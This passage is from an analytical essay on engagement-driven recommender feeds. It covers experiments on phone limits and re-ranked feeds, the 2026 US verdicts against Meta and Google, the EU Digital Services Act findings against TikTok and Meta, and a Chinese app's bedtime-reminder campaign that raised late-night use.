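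A wish to cut down can pass, just as a craving can. Someone who regrets wasting an evening may feel differently a few days later. But the effect of the limits shrank only slightly over the experiment, so for most people the wish lasted. Making people wait for extra time is another way to check whether a wish lasts. Allcott and colleagues reason that if temptation fades quickly, people who have to wait will make choices closer to the ones they would have planned. If someone still wants another half hour on Instagram after a 20-minute wait, a designer has less reason to call that wish an impulse.

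The experiment also bears on Ekstrand and Willemsen's question of whether people whose words and behaviour disagree misunderstand their own desires or are unhappy with what they do. Participants in the control group consistently underestimated their future use, but only by about 4% on average. People also correctly predicted that the payments would have a lasting effect. Yet those who knew payments were coming barely cut down in advance, even though doing so would have made the later reduction easier. They seem to have understood their behaviour fairly well without acting on that understanding.

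A person can watch more than she planned and still be glad the app exists, so this evidence does not show that leisure is a mistake. Most participants thought their phones made their lives better, and 19% thought they made them worse. Being paid to cut down raised overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. The gain came mainly from better concentration, with no significant change in happiness or anxiety. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, but cite estimates that a single platform can be worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to them. The larger figures rely on the kind of individual valuation that Bursztyn and colleagues criticise, so they may be too high. The Quickflix customers were not asked whether they would have had a better evening with *Kokoda Frontline*.

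When what a person says conflicts with what she does, her stated answer deserves more weight if she gave something up for it, repeated it later and acted on it once she had the means. Such an answer can show that her clicks leave out something she cares about, but not that her plan was wiser than her choice in the moment. Allcott and colleagues suggest a similar test for individual features. A feature is probably just engaging if people choosing in advance would want to use the app more because of it, and probably addictive if they would want to restrict their use. A language app could apply the test by letting a learner decide on Sunday whether her phone should open on a lesson all week.

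## Harm in audits, court records and regulators' findings

People can wish they used an app less even if it hasn't harmed them. In 2026, American juries and the European Commission, the EU's executive, considered the more serious charge that large platforms injure some of their users, especially children. These cases drew on memos and company data that outside researchers rarely see. But courts and regulators decide whether a company broke the law, and they can often do that without measuring how an app affects people's health.

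### Three harms and two routes

The main allegations are that platforms cause compulsive use, deprive children of sleep, and repeatedly show distressing material to vulnerable people. Each harm could come from the interface, from personalised selection, or from both.

| Alleged harm | Route through the interface | Route through personalised selection |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use | Endless scrolling and autoplay remove natural stopping points | Each video is one that this user is likely to watch |
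| Lost sleep | Notifications arrive at night, and the feed has no end | The feed is still interesting at one in the morning |
| Repeated distressing material | Autoplay starts the next video before the user can decline it | Watching one sad video leads to more of them |

A service can offer personalised selection without endless scrolling, such as a page of ten lessons chosen for the user, or endless scrolling without personalisation, such as a feed in date order. This matters for learning because a language app would need the personalised selection but could easily do without the endless scrolling. The legal cases mostly challenge the two together, but an experiment could separate their effects by giving people one, both or neither.

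A Commission spokesman said TikTok was the most-used platform after midnight among EU children aged 13 to 18, and that 7% of those aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on it (TRT World, *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar*). These figures are a good reason to investigate, but they don't show which features keep children up, or whether those children would otherwise be asleep or on another app.

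### How test accounts work

Outsiders can test a recommender by opening fake user accounts. An auditor gives each account an age and a country, then has a person or a script scroll through the feed. Half the accounts might linger on sad videos and skip everything else, while the other half watch every video for the same length of time. The auditor then labels the videos each account receives. Suppose sad videos make up 40% of the feed for the accounts that linger and 5% for the others. If the accounts match in every other respect, the lingering explains the gap. If both shares were 40%, personalisation would not be the cause, because the platform would be showing sad videos to everyone.

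The best-known work on this question concerns TikTok's For You feed, an endless stream of personalised videos. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, describes two studies by her employer, the human rights organisation Amnesty International. The studies documented how the feed can draw children who engage with videos about mental health into "rabbit holes" of depressive and suicidal content. Young people and bereaved parents also told Amnesty that the feed had made teenagers' depression and self-harm worse. Their testimony describes effects on real users' mental health, which automated test accounts can't measure, but it can't show how common those effects are.

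Scripts also behave more consistently than people. Suppose 5% of a feed's videos are sad, and each new batch copies the mix of videos that held the user's attention in the last one. A script that lingers only on sad videos will get nothing else from the second batch onwards. If a teenager instead lingers on 60% of the sad videos and 30% of the rest, the ratio of sad videos to others doubles with each batch, and the sad share rises from 5% to 10%, 17%, 30%, 46% and then 63%. The script greatly exaggerates how fast the feed changes, but under this rule even a mild tendency to linger on sad videos would eventually fill most of the feed with them.

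Real feeds are more complicated, because platforms mix in unfamiliar material and may limit repetition. If this platform capped sad videos at 20%, both users' feeds would level off at that share. An audit can detect such a cap from outside, but it can't show whether the videos made real teenagers feel worse, or how many teenagers behave like the script, which would require records from their own accounts. The result also depends on how auditors label videos, since one audit might count a video about recovering from depression as harmful and another as helpful.

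State investigators in New Mexico used test accounts to examine other risks. They posed as children on Meta's platforms and recorded the sexual solicitations they received and how the company responded. Their findings concern contact between users and Meta's handling of it, so they provide little evidence about how a feed ranks videos.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, known in court as Kaley G.M., was 20 when the trial ended. Her lawyers said she began watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at nine. They blamed features such as infinite scrolling and algorithmic recommendations for her anxiety and depression, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026), and said Instagram's beauty filters made her feel fat and unattractive. Their evidence included a message in which an Instagram employee wrote, "We're basically pushers." TikTok and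 Snap, which she had also sued, settled before the trial.

On 25 March 2026, the jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, had been negligent and acted with malice. *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (KIOS, 2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. That makes Meta's share $4.2 million and Google's $1.8 million. Meta said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", while Google argued that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

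The companies also relied on Section 230, an American law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. To overcome this defence, Kaley's lawyers had to show that the design had harmed her, whatever the videos and pictures contained. In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Instagram's design features harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". The court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. Both companies said they would appeal, so a higher court may still overturn the verdict.

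Design is much harder to separate from content in a recommender than in a notification at three in the morning, which can wake a child whatever its content. A girl might spend six hours watching cooking videos because the system predicts her taste so well, and on Kuhl's reasoning she could blame the design. If the same system showed her 30 videos about extreme dieting, the harm would depend on their content. American law therefore gives plaintiffs a reason to focus on time spent and interface features, even where the selection of material may have done more damage.

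New Mexico's prosecutors argued that Meta should also be held responsible for the harmful material its algorithms spread. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million under a consumer law. Jurors agreed that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience, WXXI News reported in *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). Meta said it would appeal that verdict too.

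The Los Angeles jury heard far more about one person than any survey could record, so its verdict is reasonable evidence that these designs can contribute to serious harm. But a civil jury only has to find this more likely than not, and negligence can be a substantial cause of harm without being the main one. The jury also awarded a single sum, which doesn't divide the harm between scrolling, recommendations and filters. One plaintiff's case doesn't establish how many other people the apps have harmed. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* reports more than 3,300 similar cases in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court. The complaint is widespread, but those claims remain largely untested.

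### The Commission's preliminary findings

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, including through their recommenders. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective means. The Act doesn't require proof that a platform injured a particular person, so a company can break the law by assessing a risk badly even if nobody knows how much harm resulted.

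In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach over its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. The Commission thought TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It also thought the app's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The phone-limit experiment in the previous section gives this second criticism some support, because limits that took more effort to override reduced use, though the participants were adult volunteers.

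In July, the European Commission reached similar conclusions about Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*, the Commission wanted Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommendations less focused on engagement. Only the last demand concerns what the system should aim for, and it leaves open what should replace engagement.

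A separate finding against TikTok in November deals most directly with personalised selection. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, and says this can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that repeated exposure may harm users even when every video complies with the platform's rules.

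TikTok calls this risk "Concentrated Content" and, in its own risk report, groups it with social comparison and extended use. It rates the risk for the whole group as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. The main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models meant to avoid recommending too many similar videos in a row. Isola points out that TikTok doesn't state in the report how much repetition these models allow. TikTok supports the lower rating partly with figures on videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the dispersion models deal with videos that TikTok permits, so the removal figures can't show whether a user still gets five sad videos in a row. An audit with test accounts could measure that directly.

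TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" and the November ones "fundamentally inaccurate", as Euronews reported in *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Meta disagreed with the July findings and pointed to its Teen Accounts, which let parents block use at night and set daily limits. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the Commission's Meta finding has a contestable legal basis and makes more sense as a strategic and symbolic act.

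The Commission does not appear to have issued a final decision in any of the three cases by December 2026. After a preliminary finding, the company can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For now, the findings are accusations. They draw on internal data, published research and interviews with experts, but the companies have not yet replied in full.

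### The American states' case

On 18 August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey became the first of 29 states in a joint federal case to take Meta to trial, in Oakland. They accused the company of designing its platforms to hook children and lying about the platforms' safety. All 29 states said it had illegally collected data from children under 13. The jury would only advise the judge, who would make the final decision (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*).

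The states opened with a company memo titled "The young ones are the best ones". Meta replied that many of the internal documents showed its efforts to protect children. Its lawyers also said that it would need data on children under 13 to train software to find and exclude them, but that the law stops it from keeping that data, according to the L.A. Times' *'The young ones are the best ones'* (2026).

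The trial ended after about a week. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Meta agreed on 26 August to pay about $17 billion over ten years, and that the judge approved the deal the same day. Roughly $5 billion of that depends on rivals such as YouTube and TikTok accepting similar restrictions. Accounts differ slightly on the amount and the number of parties, but the Greek news site ΑΝΑΤΟΛΗ, in *ΗΠΑ*, says 51 states and territories signed, while New Mexico and Florida stayed out. Meta admitted no liability. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a long trial is expensive and embarrassing, so the size of the payment is poor evidence of how much harm Meta did.

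The settlement's terms mostly concern the interface. News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026) lists a two-hour daily cap across Facebook and Instagram, a block from midnight to six in the morning, and silent notifications at night and during school hours. Teenagers will also be able to turn off autoplay or choose a feed in date order. Choosing that feed lets them avoid personalised ranking, but the terms don't change what the ranking optimises for if they keep it.

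An independent auditor will assess whether the measures work. Because the measures apply only in the states that signed, researchers may also be able to compare changes in children's sleep there with changes in Florida, which didn't sign. That could provide better evidence than the trial would have, provided Meta doesn't introduce the same measures everywhere. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effects of the caps, the night-time block and the quieter notifications, because they all start at the same time.

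### Why the mental-health evidence is disputed

The states blame Meta for contributing to a crisis in young people's mental health, while Meta says the causes are too complex to trace to one app. The companies have also argued that they can't be liable for social media addiction because the medical profession hasn't formally recognised it, though judges have been sceptical.

Establishing cause is harder. Teenagers who use social media heavily may be unhappier because of it, but unhappy teenagers may also spend more time online, and trouble at home could cause both. Randomised trials avoid this problem but have other limitations. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, paying adults to use their phones less improved their well-being only slightly, but children may respond differently. A trial that takes one teenager offline while her friends stay online could also miss most of the benefit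 of everyone leaving together, for the reasons that Bursztyn and colleagues found among students.

Both sides could also be partly right, because a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose an app worsens depression scores by half a standard deviation in 4% of teenagers and doesn't affect the rest. The average effect is 0.02 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 40,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Yet in a city with 100,000 teenagers, 4,000 would be noticeably worse off. This invented example shows how a jury could be right about one woman while large studies find little harm on average, and why the verdict in her case can't settle what the app does to most of its users.

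### Would the same rules catch a learning app?

A language app can also hold people's attention with reminders and streaks. The Digital Services Act would probably have little effect on such an app, because the act's strictest duties apply only to very large platforms. If the company writes the lessons itself, the app may not count as a platform at all.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission published on 11 November 2026, would reach further, covering apps and games as well as social media. It would let people turn off features that encourage excessive or compulsive use. Fakti's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* gives persistent reminders as an example. A streak might also qualify if it led people to use the app compulsively. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree on the text before it becomes law.

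Some members of the European Parliament object that an off switch leaves the responsibility with users. The Social Democrats want addictive features to stay off until a user explicitly agrees to them, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. That rule would suit a learner who asks for a reminder at eight o'clock, since her request would count as agreement, but it would be more of a problem for a company that relies on people leaving their default settings unchanged.

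The proposal would also stop companies from using "pay-to-progress" features on children, which could affect a reading app that sells a child the chance to skip a waiting period. The Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* also describes safeguards against personalisation that exploits people's vulnerabilities, particularly to influence what they buy. A company that offered a paid upgrade just when a learner was most anxious about losing her streak might violate these safeguards. It is less clear that they would cover a reproachful reminder that isn't tied to a purchase.

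In the United States, a child who lost sleep to keep up a streak in an app could try to sue for negligent design, but she would have to prove that she was harmed and that the design caused it. The consumer laws behind the New Mexico verdict may be a more realistic threat to companies. If a company advertised that its app taught Spanish while its own tests showed that most users learned very little, a state could accuse it of misleading users without having to show that anyone was addicted.

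Apart from such claims about results, the rules cover how an app holds people's attention and whether it harms them, but not whether they reach their goals. A regulator might not distinguish between a streak that gets someone to practise a language until she can hold a conversation and one that keeps her repeating the same ten words.

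## Experiments that gave feeds a different aim

Audits and court cases can show what engagement-based feeds did, but not what feeds with another objective would have done. Three research teams have investigated this by keeping personalised selection but changing what it selects for. One recommended articles that people would ideally want to read, another re-ranked tweets by whether users said they wanted them, and a third favoured posts that might make Democrats and Republicans dislike each other less.

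### Articles people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. Participants rated how much they actually wanted to read each article, how much they would ideally want to, and how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. The researchers used these ratings to train two sets of models, which both took a new person's read-now and save-for-later ratings of 42 posts as input. One set predicted how much that person would actually want to read each of the other ten articles, and the other predicted how much they would ideally want to.

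In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 posts and received one recommendation. They were randomly assigned to get it from the actual-preference models, the ideal-preference models or a random draw from the ten articles. Both kinds of personalised recommendation beat the random ones on every measure, so even articles picked for immediate appeal made people feel better off than random ones did.

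The two sets of models often picked the same article for a person, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they differed. The ideal-preference models were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference models were more likely to recommend an article about a salacious paternity scandal. The answers are averages on a seven-point scale, except for the choice to read and the payment.

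| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

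People enjoyed the ideal-preference articles less but thought they had gained more from them. This is good evidence that the gap Anwar and colleagues put into their model exists in real people, at least between what attracts them to an article and how they judge it a few minutes later.

It is weaker evidence that a feed of such articles would do people more good. All participants had to read the recommended article, including those who had said they would rather take a random one. This made the reactions of the two groups comparable, but on a real platform an article can only help people who open it. Suppose a rating of 1 means that an article did no good, and each further point counts as one unit of benefit. For every 100 recommendations, the actual-preference models would provide about 114 units (52 readers × 2.20 units each), and the ideal-preference models about 116 (40 × 2.91). The ideal-preference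 models' advantage almost disappears because fewer people would read the articles they recommend. This calculation is crude, since it treats ratings as amounts and ignores what people would do instead of reading, but a platform would have to consider the same trade-off.

The loss of clicks might also be larger on a real platform. When Khambatta and colleagues checked the models on the training sample, the ideal-preference picks scored 14.8 points out of 100 higher than the actual-preference picks on how much people ideally wanted to read them, while the actual-preference picks scored only 4.4 points higher on how much people actually wanted to read them. The experiment therefore compared a fairly good ideal-preference recommender with a fairly poor engagement-based one. A company with years of click records could probably find articles that are much harder to resist. Khambatta and colleagues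 expect better data to increase the effects they found, which could include the loss of clicks as well as the benefits.

Ideal preferences were no harder to predict than actual ones. The models' predictions were off by about 24 points on average for ideal preferences and 25 for actual ones. This is encouraging, given Lerman's worry that systems learn mostly about automatic reactions. However, these models learned from deliberate ratings rather than clicks.

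It is less clear that the recommendations had to be personal. In the training sample, giving everyone the article with the highest average ideal rating would have scored 65.1, only 3.2 points below the personalised picks, which scored 68.3. Personalisation added about twice as much, 6.6 points, when the aim was to match actual preferences. Perhaps people's ideals are more alike than their tastes, or perhaps ten news articles offered little room for ideals to differ. By contrast, someone learning Spanish and someone training to be a nurse would need very different recommendations.

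Khambatta and colleagues chose the ten articles because they produced large gaps between actual and ideal preferences, so an ordinary feed would probably contain less conflict between the two. The experiment took a single session and measured benefit by what people reported straight after reading. Someone may feel better off after reading about pensions but never open one. The extra 35 cents a month came from a question with no real money at stake. In the main experiment, the software inferred participants' ideals from other people's answers instead of asking them, so it was more like the Spanish app that guessed its user's goal than the one she had told her goal to.

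### Tweets people said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) used posts from people's own Twitter feeds. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets, shown in random order and not labelled by feed.

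The comparison with the newest tweets matters because someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets under almost any ranking. By comparing two feeds for the same person, the researchers could estimate the effect of the ranking separately from the effect of whom she chose to follow. The separation isn't perfect, since Twitter's recommendations may have led her to follow some of the accounts.

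Twitter's ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger than the newest tweets did, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Readers also felt angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations overall and 0.37 for political tweets. The selected tweets expressed more partisan hostility (by 0.24) and left readers with a lower opinion of the other political side (by 0.17). But readers also felt slightly happier (by 0.12), which suggests that the ranking favours strong feelings in general as well as anger.

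The results on satisfaction are more mixed than a critic of engagement might expect. For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. An earlier version of the paper, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), gives the raw answers:

| | Newest tweets | Engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: wanted | 63% | 65% |
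| All tweets: unwanted | 13% | 13% |
| Political tweets: wanted | 60% | 56% |
| Political tweets: unwanted | 16% | 22% |

Overall, engagement was a slightly better guide than recency to what people said they wanted, but it was a worse guide for politics. Kleinberg and colleagues suggested using surveys to find out which kinds of material engagement is a reliable signal for, and this study shows how that could work. For example, a platform might reasonably rely on clicks to rank recipes but give more weight to survey answers when ranking political posts.

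Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want it, and filled the feed with the ten highest-scoring tweets. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility.

However, the feed became less hostile mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. It had fewer attacks on her own side, but about as many attacks on her opponents. Asking people what they want can therefore make their feed more pleasant but also narrower. That may suit someone who uses Twitter to relax, but someone who wants to understand an election may need to hear from her opponents.

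The researchers reduced this side effect by changing how the feed broke ties. On average, users wanted about 13 of the 20 tweets, but the feed had only ten places, so chance often decided which wanted tweets got in. When the researchers instead broke ties in favour of tweets without partisan hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. A platform that followed stated preferences could often pursue a second aim in the same way, because people want far more than they have time to see.

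Milli and colleagues assembled this third feed from answers participants had already given. No one ever used it, so they could not observe whether people would have stayed longer, left sooner or come to want different things. A real platform would also have to predict most of the answers, but it would have more to choose from than 20 tweets, half of which had already passed an engagement-based ranking. It might find civil tweets from the other side that users would welcome.

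### Changing a live feed from outside

A browser extension can also change what people see as they scroll. It intercepts posts sent to the browser, passes them to a research server and displays them in a new order. This lets researchers test a different ranking without the platform's permission. However, the method worked only on desktop computers in these studies, and it usually starts with posts that the platform's own ranking has already selected.

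In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used this method on X for ten days. A Northeastern University summary gives the number of participants as 1,256. People who saw fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder. Rates of reposting and favouriting did not change significantly. Extensions can also collect material for feeds based on a user's own values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a test of such feeds with 141 people.

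In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new feed rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The experiment included 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US presidential election. About 2,700 kept their usual feeds, and the rest were randomly assigned to one of the new rankings. Posts shown to the control group also passed through the research server, so slower page loading could not explain any difference between the groups.

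The main aim was to reduce affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and about the other one. Several methods relied on "bridging" posts, which are likely to appeal to people on both sides. In the table, polarisation and reported experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day.

| Method | What it did | Polarisation | Reported experience | Time on X |
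|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar qualities | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 | −0.016 | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats or Republicans | −0.020 | −0.064 | +0.36 |
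| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model rated as valuable to both parties' supporters | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51 |
| Add News | Added news on topics the user already saw, from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics | −0.044 | −0.068 | +0.19 |

Across all five methods, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties, on a 100-point scale, narrowed by about 1.5 points from an average of about 40. Only Add News and the method that also moved toxic posts down had statistically significant effects on their own, large enough that chance alone would rarely produce them.

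Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-point change with the long-term rise in American polarisation, which has averaged about 0.6 points a year, so the change would reverse about two and a half years of that rise. This comparison makes a small effect sound large, and the 1.5-point figure is significant only at the looser 10% level. The change in the wider polarisation index, which also measures how comfortable people are having friends in each party, is significant at the usual 5% level. But the team had named ten main outcomes in advance, and a strict correction for testing that many would leave the index result short of significance. The effect is still plausible, because all five estimates are in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect on X.

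The effect might grow if a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone, because the extension did not change the feeds on people's phones and gave writers and politicians no reason to post differently. These arguments are reasonable, but the experiment could not test them.

### What happened to time and experience

The reported changes in time spent were small. People spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a company can't assume its current ranking already strikes the best balance between its own interests and society's. The rise on X supports this conclusion, since a ranking built to maximise engagement should have been hard to beat on time spent.

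The published averages for all five methods may describe only the two Uprank Bridging methods, because they match the figures for those two almost exactly on all three platforms. The five separate estimates for X average only about 0.13 minutes, or 8 seconds, and Diverse Approval cut time there by half a minute. The broader finding that a different ranking need not drive people away holds either way.

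People reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The questions covered whether they had felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly or seen something bad for the world. This result would survive the strict correction, unlike the fall in polarisation. In a blog post about the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team suggests two explanations. They had not refined the rankings by testing them on users, and news about the other side may be unpleasant to read.

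Add News had one of the largest effects on polarisation but the worst effect on users' experience, so users did not necessarily like a change that met the researchers' goal. Participants had agreed to small changes in their feeds but had not asked to feel differently about the other party. Susser and colleagues' objection to covert steering would apply to a company that made the same change without telling anyone.

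The experiment had no detectable effect on well-being. The estimate was −0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.04, so any average effect was probably very small. People spent only eight or nine minutes a day on the three sites while the extension could record them, which may be too little to affect their mood over two weeks.

A smaller experiment suggests that hiding toxic material from people's feeds can harm their mental health. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid toxic posts and comments from some of 664 desktop users for six weeks. In that group, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect.

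Loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations, seems to be part of the explanation. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and hiding a rude post from someone they know may also hide news about that person. This is one working paper with a fairly small sample, and Stray and colleagues found no change in well-being when they moved toxic posts down instead of hiding them. Still, it is a reason not to assume that removing whatever people say they dislike will make them happier.

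### Why none of this measures progress towards a goal

The three main experiments show that what holds people's attention can differ from what they value or what benefits society, and that personalised selection can serve other aims. Each also revealed a drawback. Khambatta and colleagues found less enjoyment, Milli and colleagues fewer opposing views, and Stray and colleagues worse experiences. In the experiments that measured engagement, it changed but did not collapse.

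None of these experiments asked participants what they wanted to achieve. Reading an article someone would ideally choose takes one sitting, while a goal such as learning Spanish takes hundreds of lessons. A tweet someone wants to see may be unrelated to any of their goals. The American experiment lasted long enough for participants to make progress on a goal, but its surveys covered politics, well-being and social media, not participants' own goals.

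It did include something close to a test of learning. Participants saw five recent headlines, some of them altered, and had to say which events had really happened. People who had received extra news for about three months did slightly worse than the control group, though the difference could easily be chance. Five headlines are a limited test, but the result fits the familiar problem that showing people useful material does not mean they learn it.

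A better experiment would let Spanish learners name their goal, then randomly assign them to a feed that aims for that goal or one that aims for engagement. A third group would all get the same lessons in the same order, since otherwise a good result might come from the lessons rather than the targeting. After six months, an examiner unconnected with the app would test everyone's Spanish, including those who had stopped using the app. Researchers would also ask the learners whether they still wanted to learn Spanish.

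If the goal-based feed improved scores by 0.2 standard deviations over the engagement-based one, a study with about 400 learners in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But only 40% of the participants in the American experiment completed the final survey. At that rate, the researchers would need to recruit about 1,000 people per group. They would also need to work hard to trace those who dropped out, because the people who learned least may be the most likely to leave.

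## Tests and changes on operating platforms

Outside researchers can reorder a feed in someone's browser, but they can't change the platform's ranking software or observe what it learns from the result. Companies can do both, with millions of users and for years. Their tests show the effects of changing the software itself, though the companies decide what to measure and publish.

### A campaign to send people to bed

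*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment that one of China's largest short-video apps ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The company asked 28 celebrities to record friendly videos of under 30 seconds telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. It then randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group and kept the usual ranking for everyone else. When users in the treatment group opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the software added a small bonus to the reminders' ranking scores. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee it, and it switched off for each user once one reminder had appeared.

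Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from each group. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, against 2% of the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall than the control group. The overall increase is a little over two minutes for someone who spends the typical 1.8 hours a day on the app. If the bonus affected people only by putting a reminder in their feed, it raised late-night use by about 93% among people who saw a reminder because of the bonus.

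After the campaign ended, late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the following week and 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Total use stayed almost 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Two checks suggest that the effect came through the feed. Users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the experiment did not change their use, and users did not watch more live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't select.

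### How a reminder could retrain a feed

Luo and colleagues think the software had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed them any, they had few chances to react, and it received little evidence of its mistake. They also assume that a platform doesn't revise its recommendations after every small signal, because revisions are costly. In their model, it makes a revision only if:

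ω × |θ − m| > Δ

Here θ is how much the user likes a type of video, m is the platform's current estimate, ω is the weight it gives to new data, and Δ is the smallest change worth making. Suppose θ is 0.6, m is 0.2 and Δ is 0.1. Ordinary browsing produces little data about celebrity videos, so ω might be 0.1. The estimate would then move by only 0.04, which is less than Δ, so the platform would not change the feed. If the campaign raised ω to 0.5, the estimate would move by 0.2 and the feed would change.

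On this account, the reminders kept people watching because they were celebrity videos that these people liked. The software then trained on their reactions and offered them more similar videos after the bonus ended. The company had changed what people saw but not the software's objective, so the software treated interest in a sleep reminder like interest in any other video.

The feeds shifted in roughly this way. Games' share of the feed rose by 3.9%, from 3.92% to about 4.07%. The share of anime rose by 2.2% and that of celebrity entertainment by 1.5%, while that of books fell by 2.4%. Across 38 categories, those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment tended to gain the most. Similar shifts lasted for the next eight weeks.

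### Other explanations for the late nights

The novelty or persuasiveness of the reminders wouldn't obviously explain the increase in games and anime, and those effects should have faded quickly. A better alternative explanation is that the reminders worked as advertisements, making people want more celebrity videos. Luo and colleagues tested this by separating what the feed offered from how often people played what it offered. Advertising should have raised play rates most in categories related to celebrities, but they rose in almost every category, with no clear connection to celebrity content. The researchers infer that the software had also become better at choosing videos within each category. They can't rule out that the reminders made people fonder of the whole app, though live-stream viewing should probably then have risen too.

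Their model also predicts the largest shift among users who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, because the software had the most to learn about them. The estimates fit this pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Another slight difficulty is that games gained more than celebrity entertainment, the category the campaign had promoted.

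Habit is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because if using apps is habit-forming, as the experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests, a week of late nights could plausibly lead to more. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of reshaping the feed. But people may watch different things at two in the morning. If they watch more games then, extra late-night viewing would change both the mix of videos and the training data. Comparing recommendations made at the same hour would help to separate the two explanations.

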